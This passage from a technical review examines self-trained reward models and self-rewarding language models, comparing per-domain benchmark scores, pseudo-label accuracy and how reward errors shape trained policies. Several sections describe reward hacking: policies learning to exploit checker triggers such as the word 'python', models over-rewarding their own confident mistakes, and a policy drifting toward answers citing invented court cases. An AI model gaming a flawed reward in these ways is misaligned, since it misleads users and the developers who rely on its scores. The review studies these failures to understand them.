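The third model, PairRM, is much smaller, with 0.4 billion parameters. He and colleagues trained it only on its own pseudo-labels for a different dataset of 990,000 pairs. It has no fully labelled version to compare with, so the only evidence is how its accuracy changed.

| Domain | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
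| Chat | 90.22 | 93.02 | 92.45 | 91.51 | +1.29 |
| Chat Hard | 53.29 | 43.20 | 38.38 | 42.98 | −10.31 |
| Safety | 39.80 | 84.10 | 86.51 | 88.91 | +49.11 |
| Reasoning | 48.80 | 54.44 | 58.56 | 57.09 | +8.29 |

In the SSRM experiments, self-training improved PairRM by far the most in Safety, its weakest domain. But PairRM then judged 47 fewer of the 456 Chat Hard pairs correctly, a drop too large to attribute to sampling error. This is the clearest loss in any domain in those experiments, though PairRM's average accuracy still rose from 58% to 70%.

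He et al. blame the losses on the conflict between Chat, which favours long answers, and Chat Hard, which favours simple ones. They expect this conflict to be worse in small models, which have less capacity to learn when each preference applies.

The scores support the part about model size. The smallest model lost 10 points on Chat Hard, the middle one stayed level, and the largest gained 18. These models differ in more than size. In a closer comparison, after training on a quarter of the true labels, Gemma got 36% of Chat Hard right and Llama got 59%.

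The conflict also began before self-training. Without any preference training, Gemma and Llama were close to chance on both Chat and Chat Hard. Seed training raised Gemma from 53% to 91% on Chat but lowered it from 50% to 36% on Chat Hard, and Llama's scores moved the same way. The seed labels came with the original datasets, so pseudo-labelling mistakes can't explain these drops.

The later rounds fit the explanation less well. Llama lost 1 point on Chat and gained 11 on Chat Hard in the second round, and both changes partly or wholly reversed in the third, as expected from a trade-off. But PairRM lost accuracy on both categories in its second round. He and colleagues didn't measure how strongly their models preferred long answers at any stage. Testing the models on the style-matched pairs in RM-Bench would be one way to check.

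Even accurate pseudo-labels could make this conflict worse if most pairs in the pool reward detail.

### Why accuracy below 50% is a special danger

A reward model that ranks fewer than half of the pairs in a domain correctly is less accurate there than random guessing.

To see why the 50% mark matters, take a group of pairs that look alike to the model, and suppose that a share q of their training labels is correct. If the model gives the correct answer a probability p, its average loss is

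loss = −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

The loss is lowest when the probability the model gives the correct answer equals the share of labels that are correct. With 60% correct labels, the model learns a probability of 0.6 and picks the correct answer every time, because averaging over many examples removes the effect of the wrong labels. Llama's baseline accuracy on Chat Hard is only 41%. Training on labels of that quality teaches the model a probability of 0.41, so it picks the wrong answer every time, and adding more such labels makes this outcome more certain.

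Seed labels can prevent this. If they make up a share s of a domain's training data and the pseudo-labels have accuracy a, then

share of correct labels = s + (1 − s) × a

This assumes that all the seed labels are correct. Llama's first round kept so few pseudo-labels that 46% of the labels in its training set were still seed labels. If pairs like those in Chat Hard had the same mix, and 41% of their pseudo-labels were correct, then 68% of all their labels were correct. Even if filtering had reduced pseudo-label accuracy to 31%, as in the earlier calculation, 63% of all their labels would have been correct.

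By the third round, seed labels made up only 12% of the training set. If only 41% of the pseudo-labels had still been correct, fewer than half of all labels would have been correct, and training would have reinforced the mistakes. But the model that produced the third round's labels already scored 64% on Chat Hard, which gives 69% correct labels overall. Llama may therefore have avoided this problem because its strict filter kept few pseudo-labels while the model was least accurate. A developer who starts with a permissive filter, or with hardly any seed labels for a domain, would not have this protection.

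PairRM had no seed labels to correct it. Its accuracy on Chat Hard dropped below 50% in the first round and fell further in the second, as expected from the calculation. It then recovered by almost 5 points in the third, so the decline was not simply self-reinforcing.

The Safety scores give reason not to treat benchmark accuracy as the accuracy of the pseudo-labels. Gemma's baseline on Safety was 31%, even lower than on Chat Hard, and self-training raised it to 54%. PairRM rose from 40% to 84% in one round without human labels. If PairRM had also reversed most of the safety labels in its training pool, and had learned about safety only from those pairs, its score should have dropped.

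He and colleagues suggest that PairRM's original training lacked safety data and that the unlabelled pairs began to fill that gap. But PairRM supplied every label itself, so the new pairs added no information about which answers people prefer. It probably ranked the pairs in the pool more accurately than those in the benchmark, or learned something from other kinds of pairs that carried over to safety. Choosing between these explanations would require comparing its pseudo-labels with human labels in each domain.

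### What SSRM reports only as averages

The acceptance figures cover only the whole pool, so we can't tell from them whether the confidence threshold left Chat Hard with too few labels. Pseudo-labels rose from 44% to 57% of Gemma's training set over the three rounds, and from 54% to 88% of Llama's. PairRM accepted 15%, 20% and 28% of its pool in successive rounds. More pairs passed the threshold as the models became more confident, though Gemma accepted slightly fewer in its third round than in its second.

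Calibration is also reported only for the data as a whole. After seed training, Gemma gave most of the correct answers in the remaining pairs a probability near 0.5, and it was right more often than its confidence implied. After three rounds, its confidence matched its accuracy more closely. It is reasonable for He and colleagues to take this as support for the threshold across the whole pool. But a model can be underconfident on average and still be overconfident about pairs like those in Chat Hard, where it picks the longer answer and is usually wrong.

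He and colleagues also checked whether the better reward model produced a better policy. They had two versions of Gemma label the same pairs, one with seed training only and one after three rounds of self-training, and used each set of labels for one round of DPO on a separate Gemma-2B model. GPT-4 then graded the policies on MT-Bench, a set of conversations scored from 1 to 10. The policy scored 1.41 before DPO, 1.76 after training on the first set of labels, and 2.29 after training on the second. All three scores are very low. The paper also does not report separate results for MT-Bench's different kinds of task, which include writing, mathematics and code, so the gain could have come from all of them or only a few.

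Even less detail is available for self-rewarding models. Yuan and colleagues measured how often their model ranked two answers in the same order as people did. Agreement was 78.7% after seed training, 80.4% after the first round of self-rewarding and 81.7% after the second. The test questions came from the same Open Assistant collection as the seed data, and the paper gives no breakdown by subject. Overall agreement could rise by 3 points even if it fell sharply in a domain that makes up a small part of the test.

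### Newer self-trained reward models

ConsistRM, which combines a model's current verdicts with its earlier ones, has before-and-after scores for five benchmarks but not for the domains within them. The table shows Liang and colleagues' results for Qwen3-8B. The "majority vote" version uses the model's most common current verdict as the pseudo-label. The "true labels" version uses human labels with the same reinforcement learning algorithm.

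| Benchmark | Before | Majority vote | ConsistRM | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 81.6 | 85.3 | 85.6 | 85.4 |
| PPE Preference | 63.8 | 65.0 | 67.7 | 65.4 |
| RM-Bench | 75.8 | 77.4 | 78.3 | 78.2 |
| RMB | 78.8 | 74.2 | 79.1 | 78.2 |
| JudgeBench | 54.3 | 56.8 | 56.9 | 55.4 |
| **Average** | **70.9** | **71.7** | **73.5** | **72.5** |

With majority voting, accuracy on RMB, which covers 49 kinds of everyday task, fell by 4.6 points, but the average rose by 0.8 because the model improved on the other four benchmarks. ConsistRM avoided the decline, apparently because it keeps a record of earlier verdicts. When Liang and colleagues removed only that record, RMB accuracy was 74.2, the same as with majority voting.

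ConsistRM improved scores even on JudgeBench, the hardest benchmark by starting score. The 8B model gained 2.6 points there, and Qwen3-4B gained 6.1, its largest gain on any benchmark. The exact figures are uncertain because another table in the paper gives the same 8B model scores that differ by up to a point on three of the benchmarks. ConsistRM also rewards the model for writing critiques that agree with one another, so its lead over the version trained with true labels doesn't mean that pseudo-labels are better than human ones.

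Liang and colleagues' selection of training pairs favours hard cases, because they removed every pair on which the model's verdict matched the human label eight times out of eight. The human labels were not training targets, but they did determine which pairs the model trained on. SSRM's threshold does nearly the opposite, keeping the pairs about which the model is most certain. The accuracy of ConsistRM's pseudo-labels rose from 80% to 91.5% during training, but again there are no figures by domain.

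A separate test on code pairs has no score for the untrained model, so it can't show whether self-training improved performance on code. It shows only that ConsistRM beat training on true labels by 4.5 points with Qwen3-4B and by 2.4 with Qwen3-8B. Liang and colleagues present this as generalisation from general data to code. However, the training pairs came from HelpSteer3, which includes thousands of coding examples, so code may not have been new to the model.

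GRAM-R² has scores by domain. Wang and colleagues compared it on RM-Bench with a generative reward model that used the same Llama-3.1-8B base and the same million labelled pairs, but no self-training.

| RM-Bench domain | Labelled pairs only | GRAM-R² | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 74.8 | 76.0 | +1.2 |
| Math | 81.1 | 89.8 | +8.7 |
| Code | 72.5 | 80.6 | +8.1 |
| Safety | 88.6 | 96.2 | +7.6 |

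Code was the weakest domain at first, but it improved about as much as math. Chat started out almost as weak and hardly improved, so it became the weakest. No domain got worse, but the gap between the average and the weakest domain grew from 6.7 points to 9.7. Developers might not have expected everyday conversation to fall behind.

Part of the reason may be that the unlabelled pairs came from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites with a lot of technical material. That would suit math and code better than chat, but it wouldn't explain the gain on safety.

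It is also unclear how much of the change is due to self-training. GRAM-R² was trained to write reasons before its verdicts and then trained further on human-written reasons, while the comparison model had neither kind of training. When Wang and colleagues left out the reasons and trained on the pseudo-labels alone, average accuracy was 80.4%, which is 1.2 points above the comparison model and 5.3 points below the full method. Most of the improvement therefore seems to depend on the written reasons. Reasons probably help most where a judge can check an answer step by step, which would also favour math and code over chat, but Wang and colleagues give no domain scores for the version without reasons.

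They also trained a 3B version, whose accuracy rose by 16.7 points on math, 8.4 on code and 2.1 on chat, and fell by 0.4 on safety. But the 3B model's pseudo-labels came from the 8B model, so these results show what a small model can learn from a larger one rather than from itself.

In each round, GRAM-R² kept the 500,000 most confident labels out of 750,000. Keeping 300,000 or 700,000 gave lower average accuracy on both RM-Bench and JudgeBench. Wang and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between having enough data and avoiding wrong labels. The best cut-off could well differ between domains, since a hard domain has more wrong labels at any cut-off, but they only tested applying the same cut-off to all the data.

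PerSPL treats each user as a group but reports accuracy as an average over users. Xu and colleagues did not test methods with a single shared rule, so their results can't show how much such a rule lowers accuracy for the users it fits worst.

### What happens when the labels are correct

A reward model trained on correct labels is a useful comparison because mistaken pseudo-labels can't explain any uneven gains. In *S2J*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen2.5-7B judge to solve each problem before judging answers to it. They rewarded both correct solutions and correct verdicts, using preference labels, answer checks and, for open-ended questions, a separate reward model. They call this self-evolution, but the model didn't supply its own labels.

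On RewardBench, the judge's accuracy rose from 97.5% to 97.8% on Chat, from 58.3% to 74.1% on Chat Hard, from 80.4% to 84.6% on Safety and from 80.0% to 87.5% on Reasoning. Chat Hard was the weakest domain and gained the most. So even a fairly small model can improve on Chat and Chat Hard at once, and the conflict that He and colleagues describe is not inevitable.

The method helped less on the hardest academic questions. Before training, the judge gave the wrong verdict on 33.7% of the competition mathematics problems that it could solve by itself, and on 44.5% of the graduate-level science questions. Training reduced these figures to 12.1% and 32.5%. In self-training, such mistakes would produce wrong pseudo-labels in domains where the model is capable of better ones. Asking the model to solve the problem first might improve these labels without additional human effort, though less so in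 the hardest subjects.

Training the judge on only one kind of data made it worse in another domain, even with correct labels. When Sun and colleagues trained it on mathematics pairs alone, its accuracy on questions with verifiable answers rose from 56.7% to 62.8%, but its agreement with ordinary users' preferences fell from 60.4% to 54.7%. Adding general-knowledge questions brought agreement back to 59.8%, and adding human preference data raised it to 64.3%, while accuracy on verifiable questions reached 65.5%. A filter that keeps mostly mathematics pairs could therefore harm the judge's performance on chat even if all their labels are correct.

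### Has anyone varied a domain's share of the seed labels?

None of these self-training studies varied the share of seed data from each domain. He et al. came closest, but they varied only the total number of labels. They gave Gemma between a sixteenth of the labels and all of them, ran one round of self-training each time, and found that average accuracy rose steadily with the number of labels. With half the labels, accuracy nearly matched that from the full set. The experiment with mathematics pairs did vary the mix of domains, but it used outside labels throughout.

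This leaves the legal example from the beginning largely untested. SSRM's seed labels and unlabelled pairs came from the same mixture of datasets, so a domain common in the pool was probably common among the seed labels too. But the company in the example may want to label a pool in which law is much more common than in its seed data.

A direct test would keep the number of seed labels at, say, 40,000 and lower the share of legal pairs among them from 10% to 1%, using the same unlabelled pool each time. The measurements listed earlier, taken for each mix, would show whether wrong labels or a shortage of accepted pairs did more harm to performance on legal prompts.

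## What does a weak domain in the reward do to the trained model?

A reward model's weakness in a domain matters because the policy trains on the model's scores. SSRM's self-training led to a better policy overall, but none of the self-training studies described so far examines how the reward model's mistakes in one domain affect the policy's answers there. The closest evidence comes from self-rewarding language models and from reinforcement learning with imperfect answer checkers.

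### From wrong rankings to worse answers

Suppose a policy writes four answers to a legal question during GRPO training. Two are short and correct, and two are longer and cite a court case that doesn't exist. A reward model that judges law poorly and favours detail gives the correct answers 0 and the others 2. GRPO normalises these scores to −1 for the correct answers and 1 for the others. The update then makes the correct answers less likely and the answers with the invented case more likely. DPO has the same effect if the reward model picks the wrong answer as the winner.

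Small score differences do little to limit the effect of a poor ranking. If the reward model gave the four answers 0, 0, 0.02 and 0.02, the normalised values would be the same. A nearly arbitrary ranking of legal answers can therefore change the policy as much as a well-founded ranking of chat answers.

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of imperfect checkers, mostly for mathematics and code. For rewards of 0 or 1, they measure how informative a checker is with

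J = P(accept a good answer) − P(accept a bad answer)

If a checker accepts 80% of good answers and 30% of bad ones, J is the difference between these rates, 0.5. Good answers then earn half a point more than bad ones on average, compared with a full point under a perfect checker. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) predicts that the policy improves when J is above zero, drifts when it is zero and gets worse when it is below zero. The results of its experiments on programming tasks with artificial errors matched this prediction. If a checker is equally accurate on good and bad answers, J is zero at 50% accuracy. Pseudo-labels also reinforce a reward model's mistakes when accuracy is below 50%.

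Above that point, random errors mostly slow the policy down. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reached a similar conclusion. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with reversed rewards on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% after training with correct rewards. Tolerance varies between models, however, and Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the rewards were reversed.

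Consistent errors can do far more harm than random ones, because the policy can learn to exploit them. In an arithmetic experiment from the same survey, the checker wrongly accepted answers that contained a trigger. When the trigger was the word "python", the policy's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. When it was the opening "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The policy didn't learn to exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. A reward model's mistakes in a hard domain often follow a pattern, such as a preference for longer answers, so the random-error results are probably too optimistic for such domains.

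The reward model can also become less accurate as the policy changes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows this in a toy task where the policy chooses points on a plane. The reward model ranked the initial policy's choices accurately, but its accuracy dropped quickly as the policy moved elsewhere. The true reward rose, then fell. Retraining the reward model with more weight on examples near the policy's current choices largely solved the problem. In a rare domain, the labelled pairs probably cover fewer kinds of answers, so the policy may move beyond them sooner.

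### Self-reward fidelity

When one language model both writes and judges the answers, wrong rankings can also make it a worse judge in the next round. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, studied this with a measure called self-reward fidelity:

self-reward fidelity = average of ( 1 − |trusted judge's score − model's own score| )

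Both scores run from 0 to 1, and the average covers the current policy's answers. If the judges give only yes-or-no verdicts, fidelity is the share of answers on which they agree. The trusted judge in these experiments was OpenAI's GPT-5.

Zhu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on safety prompts for three rounds, using Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding method. The model started with a fidelity of 84.8% and an average answer-quality score from GPT-5 of 89.9%. Three ordinary rounds raised the answer-quality score to 92.2%. The score reached as much as 95.6% when the researchers corrected some of the model's wrong verdicts.

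They also reversed some of the model's correct verdicts, which lowered the initial fidelity. To find out why the policy then got worse, they compared two ways of continuing after the first round. In one, the current model kept judging its own answers, while in the other, a frozen copy of the original model judged the policy's answers as the policy continued to train. Both started from the same first update, and the researchers added no further errors.

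| Initial fidelity | Change in answer quality over three rounds | Part after round one, current judge | Part after round one, frozen judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80.6% | +0.3 | −1.6 | about 0 |
| 76.3% | −6.1 | −7.2 | about 0 |
| 72.1% | −13.3 | −12.8 | −0.1 |
| 17.0% | −78.3 | −48.8 | −6.0 |

At 72.1% fidelity, the first update accounts for only about half a point of the 13.3-point loss. The rest almost disappeared when the judge was frozen. At 17.0% fidelity, the wrong labels alone caused a loss of about 30 points in the first round, and the changing judge added much more.

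The contrast between the judges is more certain than the exact figures. The loss after the first round was smaller at 67.8% fidelity (9.2 points) than at 72.1%, so chance probably affected some of the results.

Zhu and colleagues explain the amplification by the parameters that the two roles share. For a small training step of size η,

judging loss after the step ≈ judging loss before − η × (g_answer · g_judge)

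Here g_answer is the gradient for improving answers and g_judge is the gradient for improving verdicts. When they point in broadly the same direction, their product is positive and training on answers also improves the judge. Wrong labels can change the direction of g_answer so much that the product becomes negative, and a training step on answers then makes the judge worse. The proof covers only one step, so it doesn't show that the decline must continue.

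Freezing the judge lowered answer quality only slightly when training went well. On the ordinary safety prompts, quality reached 91.5% with a frozen judge and 92.2% with one that kept changing. But a frozen judge can't correct its weaknesses, so one that started out poor at law would remain so.

The fidelity a model needs to improve depends on the model and the task. Llama-3.2-3B started with almost the same answer quality as the larger Llama, at 88.6%, but its fidelity was only 71.8%. Three rounds of ordinary self-rewarding, with no artificial errors, cut its answer quality to 45.4%. Its threshold between improvement and decline was a fidelity of roughly 75% to 77%. By contrast, Qwen-3-4B improved slightly on the ARC science questions from an initial fidelity of 78.5%, a level at which the larger Llama would probably have declined on safety prompts.

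These experiments also showed that changing only the training prompts could cause collapse. The mix of prompts therefore matters, but each run used prompts from only one task, so the study did not test a mixture of strong and weak domains.

An average could hide a weak domain in such a mixture. Suppose fidelity is 90% on nine tenths of the prompts and 70% on the rest:

0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 70% = 88%

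Average fidelity is above 84.8%, the level at which the larger Llama improved, but fidelity in the weak domain is below the level at which that model lost 13 points. The average would not drop under 84.8% until fidelity in the weak domain fell below 38%. The effect on the policy is unclear. Good labels from the larger domains might keep the judge stable, or answers in the weak domain might get worse while the rest improved.

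A few dozen trusted labels per domain should usually be enough to distinguish 90% fidelity from 70%. With 64 labels, fidelity estimates for the larger Llama typically varied by 2 to 3 points.

### Over-rewarding confident mistakes

Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* that models that reward themselves tend to give high rewards to mistakes they make confidently, so their errors aren't random. This evidence comes from policies solving problems with known answers, with rewards based mainly on how often their own answers agreed.

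The simplest such reward is a majority vote. The policy answers a question several times, and each answer gets a reward of 1 if it matches the most common answer and 0 otherwise. Suppose six of ten attempts give the same wrong answer, three give the right one and one gives a different wrong answer. The six matching answers get 1 and the three right ones get 0, so nine of the ten rewards are wrong. If training leads the policy to make the common mistake in nine of ten attempts and the other attempt is right, all ten rewards are wrong.

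Giving each answer a reward equal to its share of the attempts is less extreme than majority voting. In the first case, it would reduce the average error from 0.9 to 0.58, but the common mistake would still get a higher reward (0.6) than the right answer (0.3). If the most common answer had been right, majority voting would have made no errors, so the same rule can work very well in an easy domain and be harmful in a hard one.

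Tan and colleagues separately measured three properties of the reward: how large its errors were, how closely it followed the policy's own confidence, and whether it was too high or too low. They then varied these properties while training Qwen2.5-1.5B on arithmetic. For errors of the same size, too much reward did more harm than too little, because rewarding a wrong answer makes the mistake more likely, while withholding reward from a right answer weakens a useful update. When the model generated its own rewards, errors accumulated during training and shifted towards over-rewarding.

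*Rate or Fate?* found the same difference on programming tasks. According to Gupta and Joshi, at J = 0.3 the policy scored 16.0 when most errors were rejections of good programs and 14.6 when most were acceptances of bad ones. With correct rewards, it scored 20.8.

A confidence threshold would not catch these mistakes, because the model makes them with high confidence. Tan and colleagues combined the answers of several different policies, so that one policy's confident mistake was less likely to determine the result. This beat the best method that used a single model's rewards by 6.2% and came within 3.6% of training with true answers. Combining policies should help less in a domain where they all make the same mistakes.

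### Self-generated rewards across domains

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, science and graph problems. With majority-vote rewards, only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had extra mathematical pretraining, made lasting gains in mathematics and science. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-3B improved on science at first, then collapsed after 500 steps as it converged on a single output, so that its answers always agreed with one another. Rewarding models for certainty about their own answers led to collapse in every setting.

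In the same study, Rahman and colleagues tested how many wrong answers training could tolerate by replacing the correct answers to some problems with the model's own most common wrong ones. Qwen models kept their gains on mathematics and science with up to 70% of the answers corrupted. Qwen declined on graph problems once half the answers were wrong, as did Llama on mathematics and science. How much error a policy can tolerate therefore depends on the domain as well as the model.

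Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference largely to what the models had learned before reinforcement learning. They gave Llama-3.2-3B more mathematical pretraining and fine-tuned it on worked reasoning, after which it could learn mathematics from majority-vote rewards. Fine-tuning on solutions without the reasoning didn't have this effect. Their tests excluded problems that a model always or never solved in 16 attempts, so they provide little evidence about the hardest prompts in a domain.

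The evidence that self-rewarding makes models worse at mathematics is weaker than it first appears. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained two Qwen2.5-Math models both with ordinary self-rewarding and with a version that judges one reasoning step at a time. The table shows their average accuracy on six mathematics tests.

| Model and method | After seed training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
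|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, ordinary | 51.9 | 50.2 | 51.1 | 53.1 |
| 7B, step by step | 51.3 | 53.8 | 54.2 | 55.7 |
| 72B, ordinary | 57.1 | 58.7 | 58.5 | 55.8 |
| 72B, step by step | 55.9 | 59.4 | 59.3 | 60.6 |

With ordinary self-rewarding, the 72B model's average score fell by 2.9 points between the first and third rounds. The whole decline came from two small competition tests. The model solved two fewer of the 30 problems on AIME 2024 and five fewer of the 40 on AMC 2023, while its average on the other four tests rose by half a point. These results don't establish a general decline in mathematics, although the step-by-step version did finish ahead for both models. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model can compare two possible next steps more easily than it can score a long solution.

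Models that act in an environment can also misjudge their own progress. In *S³Gym*, Shi, Tao and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play text-based games and predict the reward for each move. In five of the games, the models' predictions of whether a move would earn a positive reward were right 82% to 88% of the time. They were right only 66.5% of the time in Trust Evolution, a game about cooperating with opponents whose strategies are hidden, and 49.6% in a chess task that requires tracking the exact positions of pieces. In each of these two games, the models wrongly predicted a reward much more often than they failed to predict one they received.

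High agreement in the other games is partly due to the many moves that earned nothing, which are easy to predict. Agreement hardly predicted whether a model would improve at its next evaluation (correlation −0.01). These models reused their experience through the prompt, and their parameters did not change.

Shi and colleagues separately trained Qwen3-8B on its own games. Its score on Plants-vs-Zombies dropped from 23 to 6 after the first update and never recovered, while its score on Trust Evolution rose from 0 to as much as 30. Their explanations for the drop include unreliable self-judgements and the shift from easy training games to harder test games. The reliability figures came from other models, so they don't show which explanation is right.

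Self-judging worked much better in *Grad2Reward*, by Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026). They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to answer open-ended medical and scientific questions, with either a copy of itself or a larger model as the judge. A separate grader then scored the answers.

| Test | No training | Judged by itself | Judged by Llama-3.1-8B | Judged by Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 32.2 | 44.5 | 43.7 | 45.9 |
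| RaR-Medicine | 27.7 | 35.5 | 34.5 | 36.3 |
| ResearchQA | 41.2 | 55.0 | 56.8 | 55.4 |
| RaR-Science | 36.2 | 43.3 | 43.6 | 43.5 |

The model's own judgements were nearly as useful as those of a judge about twenty times its size. However, the smaller judge was a frozen copy of the starting model, so training the policy couldn't make it worse. It also received a list of criteria for each question and only had to decide whether an answer met each one. Similar lists might make self-judging more reliable for legal answers too, but someone with legal knowledge would probably have to write or check them.

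### Does the harm spread to other domains?

Training on legal answers changes parameters that the policy also uses for chat and mathematics, so bad legal rewards could affect answers in those domains. The clearest example in the survey by Gupta and Joshi is an experiment that trained Llama-3.2-3B with an answer checker whose errors depended partly on the format of the answer. Without a correction for these errors, the model's accuracy fell from 73.9% to 43.9% on ARC science questions, which were not part of the task the checker was grading.

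The results of Zhu and colleagues are less informative about this. They write that the damage extended beyond safety to general knowledge and science. But they trained a separate model on each kind of question, so each model declined in the domain it had trained on.

Improvements can spread from one domain to another. In the study by Rahman and colleagues, training Qwen2.5-1.5B on eight science problems with correct rewards raised its score on a mathematics test by 32.3 points, compared with 32.1 points from eight mathematics problems. Training on either subject seems to have brought out abilities the model already had. Llama-3.2-3B gained less, 7.3 points from science and 10.8 from mathematics. If good updates carry over this easily, bad ones might too, but these experiments didn't test that.

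Adding training domains can improve a policy on some problems and make it worse on others, even with correct rewards. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) compared a policy trained only on mathematics with one trained on several domains, giving each 64 attempts at the 30 problems of AIME 2025. The policy trained on several domains did better overall, with higher scores on 16 problems, lower scores on 11 and ties on three. *When Domains Interact* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on pairs of domains, such as science and logic, and found that one domain could affect the other more than it was affected in return, and that the order of training mattered.

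A more direct test would be to train several policies on the same mixture of chat, law and mathematics, but corrupt the rewards for law in only some of them. Comparing the policies' scores in all three domains would show how much of the harm spreads beyond law. Repeating the test with law at 10% and at 1% of the prompts would show whether a rare domain can noticeably harm the others.

### Does a more accurate reward model give a better policy?

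A reward model can rank more answers correctly and still produce a worse policy, because some mistakes affect training much more than others. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show why in a simplified setting with one prompt and a fixed list of answers. If the answers share no features, training changes each answer's logit, the number that determines its probability, at the rate

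rate = probability of the answer × (its reward − the policy's average reward)

Suppose a policy gives a mediocre legal answer 50% of the time, a bad one 49% of the time and an excellent one 1% of the time. Their true rewards are 0.6, 0 and 1, so the average reward is 0.31. The mediocre answer's logit rises at a rate of 0.5 × 0.29 = 0.145, while the excellent answer's rises at only 0.01 × 0.69 = 0.0069. The policy therefore moves mostly towards the mediocre answer and can stay there for a long time.

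If the reward model instead wrongly gives the mediocre answer a reward of 0, the average reward drops to 0.01. The mediocre answer's logit then falls slightly, and the excellent answer's rises at a rate of 0.0099. The reward model is less accurate, since it no longer ranks the mediocre answer above the bad one, but the policy now moves towards the excellent answer.

A wrong score has hardly any effect at first if the policy almost never writes the answer. The same is usually true if the reward model gives a wrong score to a poor answer but still places it below the policy's average. A wrong score above the average is more dangerous, especially for an answer the policy often writes, which is why the invented court cases in the earlier example would be harmful.

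Shang and colleagues used these ideas to design versions of ranking accuracy that give more weight to harmful mistakes. In tests with Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, the new measures usually predicted the trained policy's performance better than ordinary accuracy did, though their correlation with performance was still sometimes weak.

Malik and colleagues likewise conclude from their PPO experiments that good benchmark accuracy is necessary for a good policy but doesn't guarantee one. They advise developers to use a high-scoring reward model's training recipe in their own setup instead of using the finished model. A developer who finds that a reward model has low accuracy on law still has to test the policy's legal answers to know how much the low accuracy has harmed them.

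## Does balancing the unlabelled prompts help?

If a reward model does badly on law because legal prompts are rare, adding more of them to the unlabelled pool is easy but may not help much. The model's legal pseudo-labels can only be as good as what it learned from the seed labels, which may contain very little law.

Liu, Dong and Lei studied this kind of mismatch in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (September 2025, ICLR 2026). In their setting, a strong "student" model learns from the pseudo-labels of a weaker "teacher". Their evidence is a theory of linear regression and experiments with image classifiers, so applying their findings to reward models is an inference.

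A spurious correlation is a pattern that usually holds but doesn't determine the right answer. Most photos of cows show grass and most photos of camels show sand, so a classifier can learn to use the background to tell them apart. Cows on sand and camels on grass are the minority group.

### Three shares of the minority group

The training has two stages:

1. The teacher learns from a small labelled set, in which the minority group has share ℓ.
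2. The teacher labels a large unlabelled pool, in which the minority has share u, and the student learns only from those labels.

The test data has its own minority share, t. At t = 0.5 both groups have equal weight, and at t = 1 the test data contains only the minority.

Every example has core features, which determine the right answer in the same way for both groups, and group features, which indicate the group. Both models can represent the correct rule, so the teacher makes mistakes only because it has too few labels and they are noisy. In this report's terms, the minority group is rare but not inherently hard.

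Theorem 1 splits the teacher's error into two parts. One comes from fitting noise in the labels, and it grows with the number of parameters the teacher has to estimate. The other appears when the test mix differs from the labelled mix. In Theorem 2, the student's error has the same two parts, but the second also depends on the mix in the unlabelled pool. In symbols, both errors share a common factor, which is proportional to the label noise and shrinks as labels are added. Without that factor, they are

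teacher error = p + (t − ℓ)² × m

student error = q + |(u − ℓ)μ + (t − u)μ′|² / σ²

- p is the number of parameters the teacher fits for each core feature, and q is the number that effectively carry over to the student.
- μ is the difference between the two groups' averages in the teacher's group features, and μ′ is the part of it that the student's features also capture.
- σ² is the variance within a group, and m = |μ|²/σ² is the scaled squared distance between the groups.

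The student's formula leaves out a term that vanishes when pseudo-labels are unlimited.

### When teacher and student see different things

If the student's group features have nothing in common with the teacher's, then μ′ is zero and q is 1, so the student's error is 1 + (u − ℓ)² × m. This error is lowest when the pool has the same mix as the labelled data.

This result occurs because a regression line is most reliable near the average of the points it was fitted to. A student whose input doesn't include the group learns the teacher's average behaviour over the pool, and that average is most accurate when the pool resembles the teacher's training data.

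Liu, Dong and Lei give an example in which this mismatch makes the student worse than its teacher. The minority makes up 40% of the labelled data, 10% of the pool and 50% of the test. With p = 2,

teacher error = 2 + 0.01m

student error = 1 + 0.09m

The student is better when the groups are close together but worse once m exceeds 12.5, the point at which the group averages are about 3.5 standard deviations apart. At m = 25, the student's error is 3.25, compared with 2.25. More pseudo-labels can't help, because the formula already assumes an unlimited supply.

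This threshold depends on a mistake in the proof, however. To calculate how widely the group features vary, the proof uses the square of the minority share, but a mixture of two groups requires the share itself. With that corrected, and a student whose features don't distinguish the groups at all, the errors become

teacher error = 2 + 0.02m / (1 + 0.24m)

student error = 1 + 0.09m / (1 + 0.24m)

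The student's error now never exceeds 1.375, so it stays below the teacher's however far apart the groups are. The penalty for a mismatch, (u − ℓ)², remains but no longer grows without limit.

The corrected formulas also show what balancing the pool would do. Suppose the minority makes up 5% of the labelled data and m is 10.

| Error on | Teacher | Student, pool 5% minority | Student, pool 50% minority |
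|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 1.7 | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| Minority | 7.8 | 1.0 | 2.4 |

Balancing the pool more than doubles the student's error in both groups. The student still does far better than its teacher on the minority, but now does worse on the majority. Its error is the same for both groups whether or not the pool is balanced, so measuring only the gap between the groups would not reveal the increase.

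Under the published formulas, the best unlabelled pool can be more balanced than the labelled data when the student's features separate the groups more clearly and overlap with the teacher's. In one set of calculations where the minority group made up 10% of the labelled data, its best share of the pool rose from 10% to 34% as the student's features separated the groups more clearly.

### When the model teaches itself

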